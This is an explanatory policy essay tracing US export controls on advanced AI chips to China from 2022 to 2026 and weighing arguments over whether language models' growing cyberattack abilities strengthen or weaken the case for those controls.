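# Language models, Chinese cyber operations and the case for controlling advanced chips

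## What the chip controls were for, and how the stated reasons changed

Since October 2022, companies have needed a US government licence to supply the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export rules, introduced these chip controls on national security grounds and has revised them several times. Since then, language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, have become able to carry out much of a cyberattack. Security researchers have also reported that Chinese state-linked hackers use these models. A group is called state-linked when governments or security firms attribute it to a state's services or contractors.

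People disagree about what hacking by AI means for the chip controls. Some think it makes keeping chips from China more urgent. Others argue that the controls don't address the threat, because an attacker needs few chips or can use a model that anyone can download. A third group would control the models instead of the chips. All three groups rely on claims about how much computing power language models need, and for what.

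### Language models, training and inference

A language model is a program that predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. Given a sequence of tokens, the model calculates how probable each possible next token is, picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process. The calculation uses a very large set of numbers called parameters or weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable computers can run the model.

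Developers set the weights by training the model. The computer predicts each token in a passage of text, measures the error and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it, repeating this over trillions of tokens. Each model is trained once, which can occupy tens of thousands of chips for months. Inference is the computation needed each time someone uses the finished model.

A common approximation gives the scale of both. For every token, inference takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about six, because the computer must also work backwards through the model to find how much each weight contributed to the error, and the backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward one. For a model with N parameters and D training tokens:

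- training ≈ 6 × N × D operations
- inference ≈ 2 × N operations per token

People measure computing power, usually called "compute", in operations, chips or chip-hours (one chip working for one hour). Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 operations. That is 45 million times as many as the model needs to process a million tokens, roughly the length of seven or eight novels, which takes about 2 × 10^17. A country with too few chips to train such a model might therefore still be able to run one for a particular purpose, though perhaps not for hundreds of millions of customers at once.

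A frontier model is among the most capable available at a given date. Many developers keep the weights of their best models on their own computers and give customers access only over the internet, where the developer can watch for misuse and close accounts. Other developers publish the weights, so users can run these open-weight models on machines they control, without the developer's supervision, and the developer cannot recall the copies. A weaker developer can also gain part of a stronger model's ability through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. This takes less compute than training the stronger model did.

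The language models that matter for hacking are agents, which are models connected to software tools such as a command line or a network scanner. An agent issues a command, reads the result and decides what to do next, often for hundreds of steps, and all of this work is inference.

### How the rules measure a chip

AI chips do one thing extremely fast: they multiply and add large tables of numbers, many at a time. To separate them from ordinary chips BIS needed a measure of that speed. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) revised its first rule, it dropped an earlier formula that companies had calculated in different ways and adopted total processing performance (TPP):

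TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers that the chip multiplies. The H200, a data-centre chip from the American company Nvidia, performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. (Nvidia advertises twice that speed for calculations where the chip can skip zeros, but TPP doesn't count this.) The chip runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but each number is half as long, so the TPP is the same. A manufacturer therefore can't change the chip's TPP by quoting its speed at a different precision. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports a calculation by the news site TechCrunch that 12 million TPP equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, which is 16,000 per chip and roughly matches the figure above.

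TPP measures arithmetic and leaves out memory, which matters for inference because a chip generating text has to fetch the model's weights from memory repeatedly, and this often slows it down. BIS later added a limit on memory speed for some chips.

### October 2022: weapons, intelligence and surveillance

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, made the general case for the controls in a speech on 16 September 2022, three weeks before the first rule. He said that the United States had once been content to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in key technologies, but that in advanced chips it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". This argument doesn't depend on a particular threat, because if many military and economic abilities depend on advanced chips, a wider lead is worth having whatever China would do with them.

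In the preamble to its rule of 7 October 2022, which explains the reasons for the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2022) wrote that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to improve military decision-making, planning and logistics. It said China also used them for autonomous systems for electronic warfare, radar, jamming and signals intelligence (the interception of communications and other electronic signals). BIS also listed weapons design, including nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and the surveillance of Chinese citizens.

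BIS did not mention cyberattacks or language models in the preamble, which it published almost two months before ChatGPT was released. The closest it came to cyberattacks was the phrase "advanced intelligence collection and analysis", which could cover sifting through what hackers have stolen.

Other parts of the rule also treated chips as calculating machines for the armed forces. As well as limiting individual chips, BIS restricted items bound for any Chinese supercomputer. It defined a supercomputer as a system that fits within 41,600 cubic feet and can perform 100 petaflops (100,000 trillion operations a second) on 64-bit numbers, or 200 petaflops on 32-bit numbers. Physicists use numbers this long to simulate explosions and missile flight, whereas developers train language models mostly using numbers of 16 bits or fewer. BIS also tightened restrictions on 28 Chinese organisations already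 on its Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that face extra licence requirements. Seven of the 28 were national supercomputing centres, and several others, such as Dahua and Megvii, sold surveillance technology.

The rule restricted direct sales and also covered chips made in other countries with American technology. It covered chipmaking equipment too, so that China could not make its own chips. BIS reviewed most applications to ship chips under a "presumption of denial", meaning that officials would refuse unless the applicant gave them strong grounds to agree.

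When it discussed chipmaking equipment, BIS gave a reason to restrict the chips for everyone in China, not just for its army. Earlier controls applied mainly where a seller knew that a product would serve a forbidden purpose. China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which joins civilian research and industry to defence, made such purposes hard to see from outside. Language models raise the same difficulty. One data centre can train a model that writes advertising copy and also finds flaws in software, and the seller of the chips cannot tell which use will follow.

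### October 2023: cyberattack enters the list

A year later, in its 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) shifted its argument from calculations to trained models, singling out "large dual-use AI foundation models". A foundation model is a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks, and language models are the best-known kind. "Dual-use" means useful for both civilian and military ends. BIS argued that these models could improve the design and use of weapons and make military decisions faster and more accurate.

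It then listed eight applications in advanced warfare where frontier models had the most potential. The first was uncrewed combat systems, and the last was "cyber attacks". Target recognition and the guidance of hypersonic weapons were among those in between.

The official cyber argument therefore dates from October 2023, when language models could do little hacking by themselves. It was a very brief forecast, for which BIS gave no example and cited no source. The only intelligence document BIS cited in support of its concerns about AI was the US intelligence community's threat assessment of February 2023. BIS used it to show that China wanted to surpass the American military and was rapidly improving its AI and data analysis.

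The concern with training changed which chips BIS controlled. The 2022 limit had depended partly on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips, and Nvidia soon sold Chinese customers versions with a slower link. BIS wrote that chips the original limit did not cover could train models nearly as well as those it did. It then put any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more in the strictest class, and the H200's TPP is more than three times that threshold.

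BIS also closed off the obvious workaround of buying a larger number of smaller chips. It did this by introducing performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. A data-centre chip with a TPP of only 1,600 falls in the strictest class if its density is 5.92 or more. To escape that class, a designer would have to spread the same performance over more than about 270 square millimetres of silicon (1,600 ÷ 5.92), which makes the chip more expensive to produce. A second, less strict class covered some less dense chips that BIS believed a sufficiently wealthy buyer could still combine to train large models.

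In the 2023 rule, BIS also noted reports that Chinese companies were buying restricted chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres outside China. It extended the licence requirement to many more countries and asked cloud companies for advice on further rules. A member of Congress had passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would fill the gap left by American suppliers. BIS replied that it shared the concern about controls that put American companies at a disadvantage and meant to keep the rule as focused as it could. It did not estimate how soon Chinese chips might fill the gap.

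### January 2025: a control on the models themselves

In its last days, the Biden administration issued a much broader rule, known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It required licences for advanced chips across most of the world, with exceptions for close allies and small orders, and capped the quantity for many countries. In the press release, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), BIS warned that as models improve, more people gain abilities that once took specialised skill. Its examples were chemical and biological weapons, "powerful offensive cyber operations" and mass surveillance.

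Cyber operations had gone from the last item in a list of battlefield uses to one of the main dangers. BIS also now wrote about "malicious actors", a term that could include criminals and terrorists as well as the Chinese state, and about their access to models that others had trained.

That second worry is why the rule included the first American export control on model weights. If a hostile state can steal or buy the weights of a frontier model, it needs chips only for inference. The control applied to closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more. An H200 running at 40 per cent of its top speed performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so a training run of that size would take about 70 million chip-hours, or a little over three months on 30,000 chips.

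BIS exempted all open-weight models. It also exempted closed models, even those above the threshold, if they were less capable than the best open-weight model. The exemptions had some logic, because a licence requirement cannot stop China from downloading a published model, and restricting a weaker one achieves little. But the control would cover fewer closed models whenever someone published a better open-weight model. BIS also justified the rule partly by citing offensive cyber operations, yet the rule gave no protection against an open-weight model that could conduct them.

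On 13 May 2025, two days before companies would have had to comply, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it in the meantime, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. The same day, it warned companies that using certain chips from Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, could violate American export law. The withdrawal came amid protests from industry and allied governments over the rule's effects, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Their objections concerned the system's reach and burden and had little to do with whether AI would help hackers, so it would be a mistake to read the withdrawal as a judgement on that question.

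### January 2026: leadership without a named threat

The next change loosened the controls. On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that the United States would allow shipments of the H200 and similar chips to approved customers in China, according to The Computer & Internet Lawyer's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), followed on 15 January 2026. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 meets both conditions, but exporting it to China still required a licence, which officials could refuse.

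BIS justified the rule by citing American "technological superiority" and the security benefits of leadership in AI. The rule's background section doesn't list Chinese military uses, mention a cyber threat, or explain how selling H200s to China would preserve American leadership.

The licence conditions give a better idea of BIS's aims. An exporter had to show that sales to China would not delay American customers' orders, and that it would ship China no more than half the quantity of the same product shipped for use in the United States. An American laboratory had to test the chips. The Chinese buyer had to keep out military users and prevent unauthorised use of the chips over the internet. BIS wrote that the conditions should keep China's advanced computing from exceeding American capabilities or supply.

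Sullivan's speech and the January 2026 conditions are both based on keeping an American lead over China, and neither depends on a particular weapon. Sullivan wanted the lead to be as large as possible, while the conditions seem designed to ensure only that there is one. Such a policy can allow a good deal of Chinese progress, including in hacking, as long as the United States stays ahead. BIS did not address the empirical question of whether a smaller lead is enough for security.

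### November 2026: renting chips, and cyber-espionage

Ten months later the same administration tightened the controls again, this time against remote access. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes remote access as using chips in another company's data centre, typically by renting them, without receiving the hardware. For instance, a Chinese developer could train a model on Nvidia chips in Malaysia without importing any. The new rule, in force since 19 November 2026, requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre, in any country, that rents out large amounts of compute to companies with headquarters in China.

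In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security presented the rule as a way to stop companies from avoiding existing restrictions by computing in third countries. If the limits on shipping chips make sense, this is a reason to limit renting them too, but by itself it doesn't strengthen the case for the original limits.

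Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes the rule's general aim of keeping certain foreign actors from using American computing technology to threaten US security and foreign policy interests. Derek Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) quotes a more specific aim from the rule, hindering companies from countries of concern that try to "train advanced SI models". ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the administration's new name for AI.) The emphasis on training is the same as in 2023.

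Soumyarendra Barik of The Indian Express paraphrases the Commerce Department as saying that the controls were necessary because advanced AI systems could help to develop sophisticated weapons, conduct cyber-espionage, disrupt critical systems and support military operations. If the paraphrase is accurate, hacking is now one of the four reasons and perhaps two, since an attacker can disrupt a power grid or a hospital through its computers. "Cyber-espionage" also describes what security firms have long attributed to Chinese groups more exactly than "cyber attacks", the term used in 2023.

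The same rule removed the control on model weights. Holland & Knight note that it deleted that whole category from the regulations, along with most of the AI Diffusion Rule, and so formalized the rescission BIS had announced in May 2025. Oddly, the government was again citing cyber operations as a reason for export controls while repealing the only one that applied directly to models capable of such operations. The practical loss was small because nobody had ever enforced that control. But the cyber argument now depends on chip controls alone, and it holds only if restricting chips restricts hacking.

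### How much weight an official reason can bear

Cyberattack has come and gone as a stated reason for the government's chip controls. It was absent in 2022, appeared at the end of a list in 2023, was presented as a main danger in January 2025, was missing from the background to the January 2026 rule and returned that November. Language models improved steadily throughout, so their progress cannot by itself explain why the reason disappeared and came back.

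Part of the explanation may be who wrote the November rule. BIS, unusually, announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's security staff. WilmerHale read this as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule. Timing probably mattered too. Morrison Foerster describes the rule as coming amid worldwide attention to the diversion of chips to China and the prospect of close questioning by Congress. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026), which covers 2025 and the first half of 2026, describes the government as using export controls more as a tool of foreign policy and less as one reserved mainly for national security.

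The law gives another reason to treat a rule's preamble as good evidence of how the government chose to justify the rule, but rather weak evidence about the threat or the rule's effect on it. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, on which BIS relies for all these rules, lets the agency act for national security or foreign policy purposes without first publishing a proposal and answering comments. BIS has to connect a rule to such a purpose, but it does not have to prove that the threat is likely or that the rule will reduce it.

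A change in the official reason does not show whether the new reason is sound. An agency may adopt an argument for political convenience and still be right. The cyber argument succeeds only if language models give attackers a substantial advantage, that advantage depends on compute that the controls can withhold from China, and the resulting delay is of some use to defenders. BIS has asserted something close to the first condition, but its explanations for the five rules largely assumed the other two.

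| Date | What BIS did | Threat it stated |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricted advanced chips, supercomputer parts and chipmaking equipment for China | Military decision-making, electronic warfare, signals intelligence, weapons design, surveillance; no mention of cyberattack |
| October 2023 | Covered more chips, through TPP and performance density, and more countries | Frontier models in warfare, with "cyber attacks" last of eight uses |
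| January 2025 (dropped in May 2025, never enforced) | Required licences for chips across most of the world and for the weights of the most advanced closed models | Chemical and biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, mass surveillance |
| January 2026 | Eased review of H200-class chips for China | No specific threat; American technological superiority and AI leadership |
| November 2026 | Restricted chips for foreign data centres that rent compute to Chinese companies; repealed the control on weights | Circumvention; also, as Barik reports, weapons, cyber-espionage, disruption of critical systems and military operations |

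## The argument that language models strengthen the case for chip controls

BIS named a cyber threat but did little to connect it to chips. Advocates of tighter controls have since made much of that connection themselves, especially after April 2026, when the American developer Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit software flaws by itself. These advocates include David Feith, formerly the National Security Council's senior director for technology and now at the Hudson Institute, a think tank. Two other think tanks, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD) and the Foundation for American Innovation, also support tighter controls, as do Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

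None of them sets out every step, but put together their argument has four premises:

1. Developers who use more compute get more capable models.
2. Capable models are already useful for attacking computer systems, whereas in 2022 most military uses lay in the future.
3. Compute also limits how many agents an attacker can run at once.
4. China is short of advanced chips, and American controls help to keep it short.

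If all four are true, denying China chips should delay its best hacking agents and reduce the number it can run.

### From fewer chips to later models

Amodei's January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* illustrates the first premise with invented numbers. A model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20 per cent of a set of coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 per cent and a $100 million model 60 per cent. In this example, each tenfold increase in spending adds 20 percentage points.

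Amodei was writing just after the Chinese company DeepSeek had come close to the best American models at lower cost, which seemed to undermine the controls. He replied that cheaper methods don't reduce the value of chips, because companies spend the savings on better models. A method that halves the cost of training adds about six points on his curve. If everyone adopts it, a developer with a tenth of its rival's compute is still 20 points behind. If only the developer with less compute has it, the gap falls to 14 points, but Amodei expected American companies to make the same savings soon.

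The essay also allows a rough estimate of the delay. Amodei guessed that methods and hardware together make training about four times as efficient each year. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of its rival's compute would need about 20 months to reach the rival's present level, even with no more chips. With a half or a third of the compute, it would need six to ten months. This fits what he wrote about DeepSeek, which he thought had a half to a third as many chips as the major American companies and a model that performed close to American models seven to ten months older. But these figures are his guesses, and one company is weak evidence. Faster efficiency gains would also weaken the advocates' case by shortening the delay. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, the 20 months would shrink to 12.

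Some critics expect a shortage of chips to push Chinese developers into inventing better methods. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, argues that developers find new methods by running experiments, which also take compute. The company expects the advantage of having more compute to compound as models do more of the research.

### From capable models to attacks

The premise about attacks is the recent one. In Welch and Schneider (2024), *Biden's Final Export Control Salvo Misfires*, Jordan Schneider, who runs the newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk, gave a four-step case for the controls that did not depend on what models could already do. He argued that the United States is in competition with China, that chips and AI will shape the century, that hardware is where democracies can best keep an advantage, and that only government action can preserve it.

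In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Mythos Preview "proves beyond doubt" that models are tools of national strategic consequence. Anthropic argued that a government controlling a model with a new military ability could use it within weeks.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding disputes that speed in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his newsletter ChinAI. He writes that electricity took decades to change armies, and did so mainly through communications, transport and logistics. He also points out that Anthropic's source for "weeks" was a discussion of weapons development in Ukraine. This is a good objection to confident predictions about drones or military command. It is probably weakest for hacking, because an agent is software and existing hacking groups can try a new one without waiting for anything to be manufactured.

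Amodei's picture of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" illustrates the premise about numbers most clearly. He imagines 100 million of them, with 10 million assigned to collecting and analysing intelligence and another 10 million to weapons research. The number a country could run would depend on its chips.

FDD Action's *Strengthening Export Controls* (2026), a briefing for Congress from FDD's sister organisation, estimates that one running copy of Mythos Preview needs 25 to 50 of Nvidia's B200 chips, at about $35,000 each. That is $875,000 to $1.75 million per copy, and a thousand copies would need 25,000 to 50,000 chips. But one copy can usually serve many users at once, so each agent would need fewer chips.

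This premise would hold even if someone stole an American model, because the thief would still need chips to run it. The premise matters much more for a campaign against thousands of targets than for a single careful intrusion.

The fullest account of China's chip shortage is *AI and the American Dream*, Feith's (2026) testimony to the Senate banking committee on 11 June 2026. Feith called compute the likely "decisive factor" in the competition and China's "principal chokepoint". He said that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best. He also cited an estimate that Huawei would make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, against American production of 6.89 million. That is about 1 to 2 per cent of the American total, though Feith acknowledged that China was also getting chips by smuggling and by renting them abroad.

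Advocates usually claim only that the controls delay China. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (Bresnick, 2026), an article for Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, calls them "a delaying tactic that buys the Pentagon time". At the FDD Action briefing, Craig Singleton of FDD asked Congress to judge them by the friction they cause Beijing and the time they give Washington. This is easier to defend than a claim that China can't get the technology, but it makes the value of the policy depend on how the United States uses the time. Bresnick therefore wants American forces to prepare for what the Chinese military is building.

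### Three aims that advocates run together

People who agree on all four premises can still want different things from the controls. Some want to keep chips from the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, and from the security services. Others want to slow all Chinese AI development, or to keep the United States ahead. The numbers in the table refer to the premises above.

| Aim | Premises it needs | What else must be true |
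|---|---|---|
| Keep chips from the PLA and security services | Models help attackers (2); compute limits the number of agents (3) | Sellers can recognise military buyers, and the PLA can't get the same help from civilian companies |
| Slow all Chinese AI development | All four | A delay for the whole country also delays its hackers |
| Preserve an American lead | More compute gives better models (1); China is short of chips (4) | Being ahead makes the United States safer |

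FDD's *Why Export Controls Work* (2025) moves between the first two aims. It describes the controls as steering technology away from high-risk users such as the PLA, then says their purpose was to "slow, shrink, and degrade" China's progress at the frontier. An official could support the first aim without the second. The January 2026 rule on the H200 comes fairly close to that position. Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) reports that officials will probably refuse sales linked to military, intelligence or surveillance programmes.

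General-purpose models make this narrow policy hard to carry out. Bresnick describes two ways American chips help the PLA. The PLA can acquire the chips itself, probably through third-party distributors, and checks on buyers might stop some of this. A civilian company can also train a language model on American chips, and the PLA can then adopt the finished model. DeepSeek's models appear repeatedly in PLA procurement documents.

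Checking who buys the chips does nothing about the second route. The buyer may be an ordinary company with no military customers, and if it publishes the weights, it won't know who uses them. It also can't easily remove the dangerous abilities, because a model that can find software flaws for a programmer to repair can also find them for a hacker to exploit. To keep the PLA from using the best Chinese models, the United States would have to stop Chinese companies from training them, which means slowing Chinese AI in general. The November 2026 rule on renting chips follows this logic. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule's test is where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, not whether it has military ties.

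The broader policy would restrict civilian uses of AI in China, a drawback its supporters don't always admit. In a footnote to his 2025 essay, Amodei wrote that the goal was to prevent "military dominance" and not to deny China the benefits of AI in science and medicine. But he proposed keeping China from getting millions of chips, and hospitals would have to share whatever was left with everyone else. They might use American models instead, but Anthropic refuses to serve companies in China or companies elsewhere with majority Chinese ownership. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, described this ban to a Senate subcommittee in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025). Amodei's comparison of H200 sales to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", reported in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026),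 overlooks the same problem, since nuclear weapons have no comparable use in medicine.

The United States could widen its lead over China by building faster, without slowing China at all. Chip controls might also help it build faster. A coalition letter in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Strengthening the U.S. Export Control Regime* (2026) argues that sales to China worsen shortages for American and allied buyers. Anthropic thinks tighter controls and measures against distillation could together secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028.

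Amodei combined two of the aims in a September 2026 essay. Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO's China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as 'Hostile' and 'Groundless'* (2026) quotes him as writing that his measures would slow China enough to widen the American lead over three to five years. However, the American lead can grow even while Chinese hackers' agents improve, so achieving one aim does not guarantee the other.

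In the same essay, Amodei called for a worldwide slowdown of AI that would need China's cooperation, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). Ding had warned in May that tighter chip controls would undermine such cooperation, but Anthropic expects talks to go best when the American advantage is large.

### What Mythos Preview can be evidence for

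Advocates have drawn several lessons from Mythos Preview. Feith called it a warning of how powerful AI-enabled cyber capabilities "may become". Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, speaking at the FDD Action briefing, cited it as evidence that the United States was clearly ahead, because Chinese models could not yet match its ability to find software flaws. Anthropic argued that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese Communist Party would have had first access and could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure.

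The model's abilities are direct evidence only that models are useful for cyberattacks. They support chip controls only if they came largely from the scale of the computation rather than from data or a training method that others could easily copy. FDD Action's speakers estimated that the whole project used tens of thousands of chips, perhaps 100,000. That fits the argument, but it is an outside estimate and doesn't show that a smaller project would have failed.

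The argument also requires that a shortage of chips is what held Chinese developers back. Anthropic says they also lack revenue and capital, which more chips would not fix directly. The argument further assumes that Chinese developers have no much quicker way to gain the same ability. Chhabra complained that Chinese laboratories use distillation to make up for their lack of compute. If that works for hacking skills, chip controls would delay China by less than the gap in chips suggests. Anthropic replies that distillation also needs a minimum amount of compute, so controls would hinder it.

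The argument from a hypothetical Chinese Mythos also assumes that the Chinese government would have got the model first and that the model would have helped attackers more than defenders. Ding grants that the first assumption has some validity, because Chinese rules on reporting software flaws might oblige a developer to share what its model finds, though he considers the rules ambiguous. He is not convinced of the second. Anthropic's own example is defensive. With access to Mythos, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. This is some evidence that having such a model first is valuable, because defenders can then repair flaws before an attacker has a comparable one.

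A Chinese model released in July complicated the argument. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked above most American models, and the company soon published its weights, according to *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (2026), on the site ChinaTechNews. A general ranking is weak evidence of hacking ability, but the Foundation for American Innovation's letter cites reports that Kimi K3 was trained using restricted Nvidia chips, at least partly in China. If those reports are right, the model is evidence that leading Chinese developers want American chips and that the controls had not stopped them from using them.

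### The interests of those who argue

Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, including Moonshot, which it has accused of illicitly distilling its models. It hopes for a 2028 in which Chinese AI companies hardly compete for customers outside a few autocracies and American AI is "the backbone of the global economy", and it would profit from that outcome. It also needs large numbers of chips, so it stands to gain if fewer go to China. Amodei denied in 2025 that controls were a way to "duck the competition". He may well believe that, but controls would still reduce the competition Anthropic faces.

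Chinese critics make the commercial charge openly. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, published it and Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, repeated it, so both publishers have their own stake in the dispute. Ding separately argues that many people qualified to criticise Anthropic's paper now work for the company or hope to, including former Biden officials who shaped AI policy.

Other advocates don't sell models, but they have interests of their own. Feith held government posts dealing with China and technology, so he was judging policies close to his former work, and FDD Action campaigns for particular bills. Anthropic's interest is a good reason to check what it reports about its own model and its rivals, but a weaker reason to dismiss the case for controls. Feith rests that case mostly on chip production, and Bresnick mostly on PLA procurement records.

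## The argument that language models weaken the case for chip controls

People oppose the chip controls, or at least the strictest version of them, for different reasons. Some say China already has enough chips to build a model like Mythos Preview. Others want Chinese companies to keep buying from Nvidia so that Huawei grows more slowly. Still others point to the harm from Chinese retaliation, or doubt that chips still give the United States much leverage over Chinese AI.

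Only the claim about Mythos Preview concerns hacking. The doubt about chips concerns how cheaply developers can train language models. The arguments about Huawei and retaliation are about trade and industrial policy, and people could make them even if no model had ever broken into a computer.

### Whether China already has enough

A model can be good enough to help a hacker get into a particular network without being the best in the world. If such a model takes a modest number of chips to train, China can build it despite the controls. If another developer has published the weights of one, China can simply run it, which takes far fewer chips than training. A government short of chips can also supply its security services first, so chatbot companies would feel a national shortage before those services did.

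This argument gets stronger as training costs fall. Amodei guesses that training becomes four times more efficient each year. At that rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would need about 6,000 in two years. But part of that gain comes from better chips, which the controls are meant to keep from China.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, made the argument in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026, a few days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Patel asked whether American security would suffer if China had the chips to train such a model and run millions of copies. "Mythos was trained on fairly mundane capacity, and a fairly mundane amount of it," Huang replied, adding that this compute was "abundantly available in China". He said China could make up for slower chips by linking more of them together, because it had plenty of energy and empty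 data centres. He also said China had already passed the threshold of compute that would make it a threat.

Huang didn't say how many chips Mythos Preview took, and he may not know, since Anthropic also uses chips from Amazon and Google. FDD Action estimated tens of thousands, perhaps 100,000. If China relied on Huawei alone, the estimate Feith cited implies that a project of that size could take anywhere from a fraction of Huawei's annual output to more than all of it. Huang may be right that China could manage it, but his word "abundantly" is probably too strong.

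Patel agreed that China could eventually train such a model, but he cited estimates that it had a tenth as much computing power as the United States. He argued that American companies would therefore train one first and could repair their software before China caught up. He also thought a million AI hackers would be much more dangerous than a thousand. Huang answered, "We should always be first and we should always have more," but said that the outcome Patel described would require China to have no computing power at all.

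By Amodei's figures, a developer with a tenth of its rival's compute is about 20 months behind, regardless of how many chips it has.

Huang and Patel disagree mainly about whether there is a threshold. Huang treats the threat as something China either can or can't produce, while Patel argued that any extra compute helps. Huang's view better fits a single careful intrusion, while Patel's better fits a campaign against thousands of networks. Any threshold can also rise, because attackers need a better model once defenders have repaired the flaws that a Mythos-class model finds.

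Chinese companies don't behave as if they had enough compute. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that the November 2026 rule on renting chips "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. The same article describes a study that found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models. The patterns suggest that developers trained the models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are a generation newer than the H200 and which the United States doesn't allow Nvidia to sell to China. All this is good evidence against Huang's claim that China has plenty of compute, but weaker evidence against the narrower claim that hackers have enough, since a company with hundreds of millions of users wants far more compute than a hacking group.

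The study also suggests that China has some of its compute only because chips get past the controls. Huang conceded part of this at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, saying, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (L.A. Times, *‘I need to be more careful’*, 2026). If smuggling is the reason China has enough compute, the government could enforce the controls better instead of dropping them.

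Huang also wants to sell to the market he was discussing. He has put the Chinese AI market at $50 billion and complained that it was "effectively closed to U.S. industry", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that Nvidia once sought permission to sell Blackwell chips there. Its actual Chinese business is small, with licensed sales of $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2026, or about 2 per cent of revenue, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. Nvidia's stake is therefore mostly in sales it hopes to make. At the December hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of raising Nvidia's profits by putting national security at risk, according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO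 Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026).

### Keeping Chinese developers on American chips

David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, defended some chip sales to China in 2025 but opposed selling it the best American chips. *US Shouldn't Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says* (Lowe, 2025) reports that he called the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market, a "deprecated chip" when the government let Nvidia resume selling it. In *Trump AI Czar David Sacks Defends Reversal of China Chip Curbs* (Bloomberg, 2025), he said the United States wasn't selling "the latest and greatest chips" but could "deprive Huawei".

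Such sales might hold Huawei back in two ways. A company that buys from Nvidia has less reason to buy from Huawei, leaving Huawei with less money and fewer customers to help it improve its products. Chinese developers also keep writing software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and moving that software to another company's chips takes a lot of work. Huang told Patel that half the world's AI developers were in China and that the United States should not give them up.

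Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has spoken of getting China "addicted" to American AI technology, according to ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*. In the same episode, Jordan Schneider mentions another argument for selling chips to China, which is that a conflict over Taiwan becomes less likely if China depends on chips made there.

Huang again discussed Huawei in the remarks he prepared for House members on 1 December 2026. He wrote in *‘I take full responsibility’* that restricting American suppliers can give Huawei "a protected home market" in which to grow, and he warned against repeating what happened with 5G mobile networks. He added that national security required limits on sales. So he and Sacks both accept some controls, and their argument is about which chips the controls should cover.

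The plan needed China's cooperation, and China had already shown some reluctance. In September 2025, the Chinese internet regulator told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering another chip that Nvidia had adapted for China, according to City AM's *Nvidia boss tells China ‘We won’t operate where we’re not wanted’*. Officials reportedly believed that Chinese chipmakers could meet the demand.

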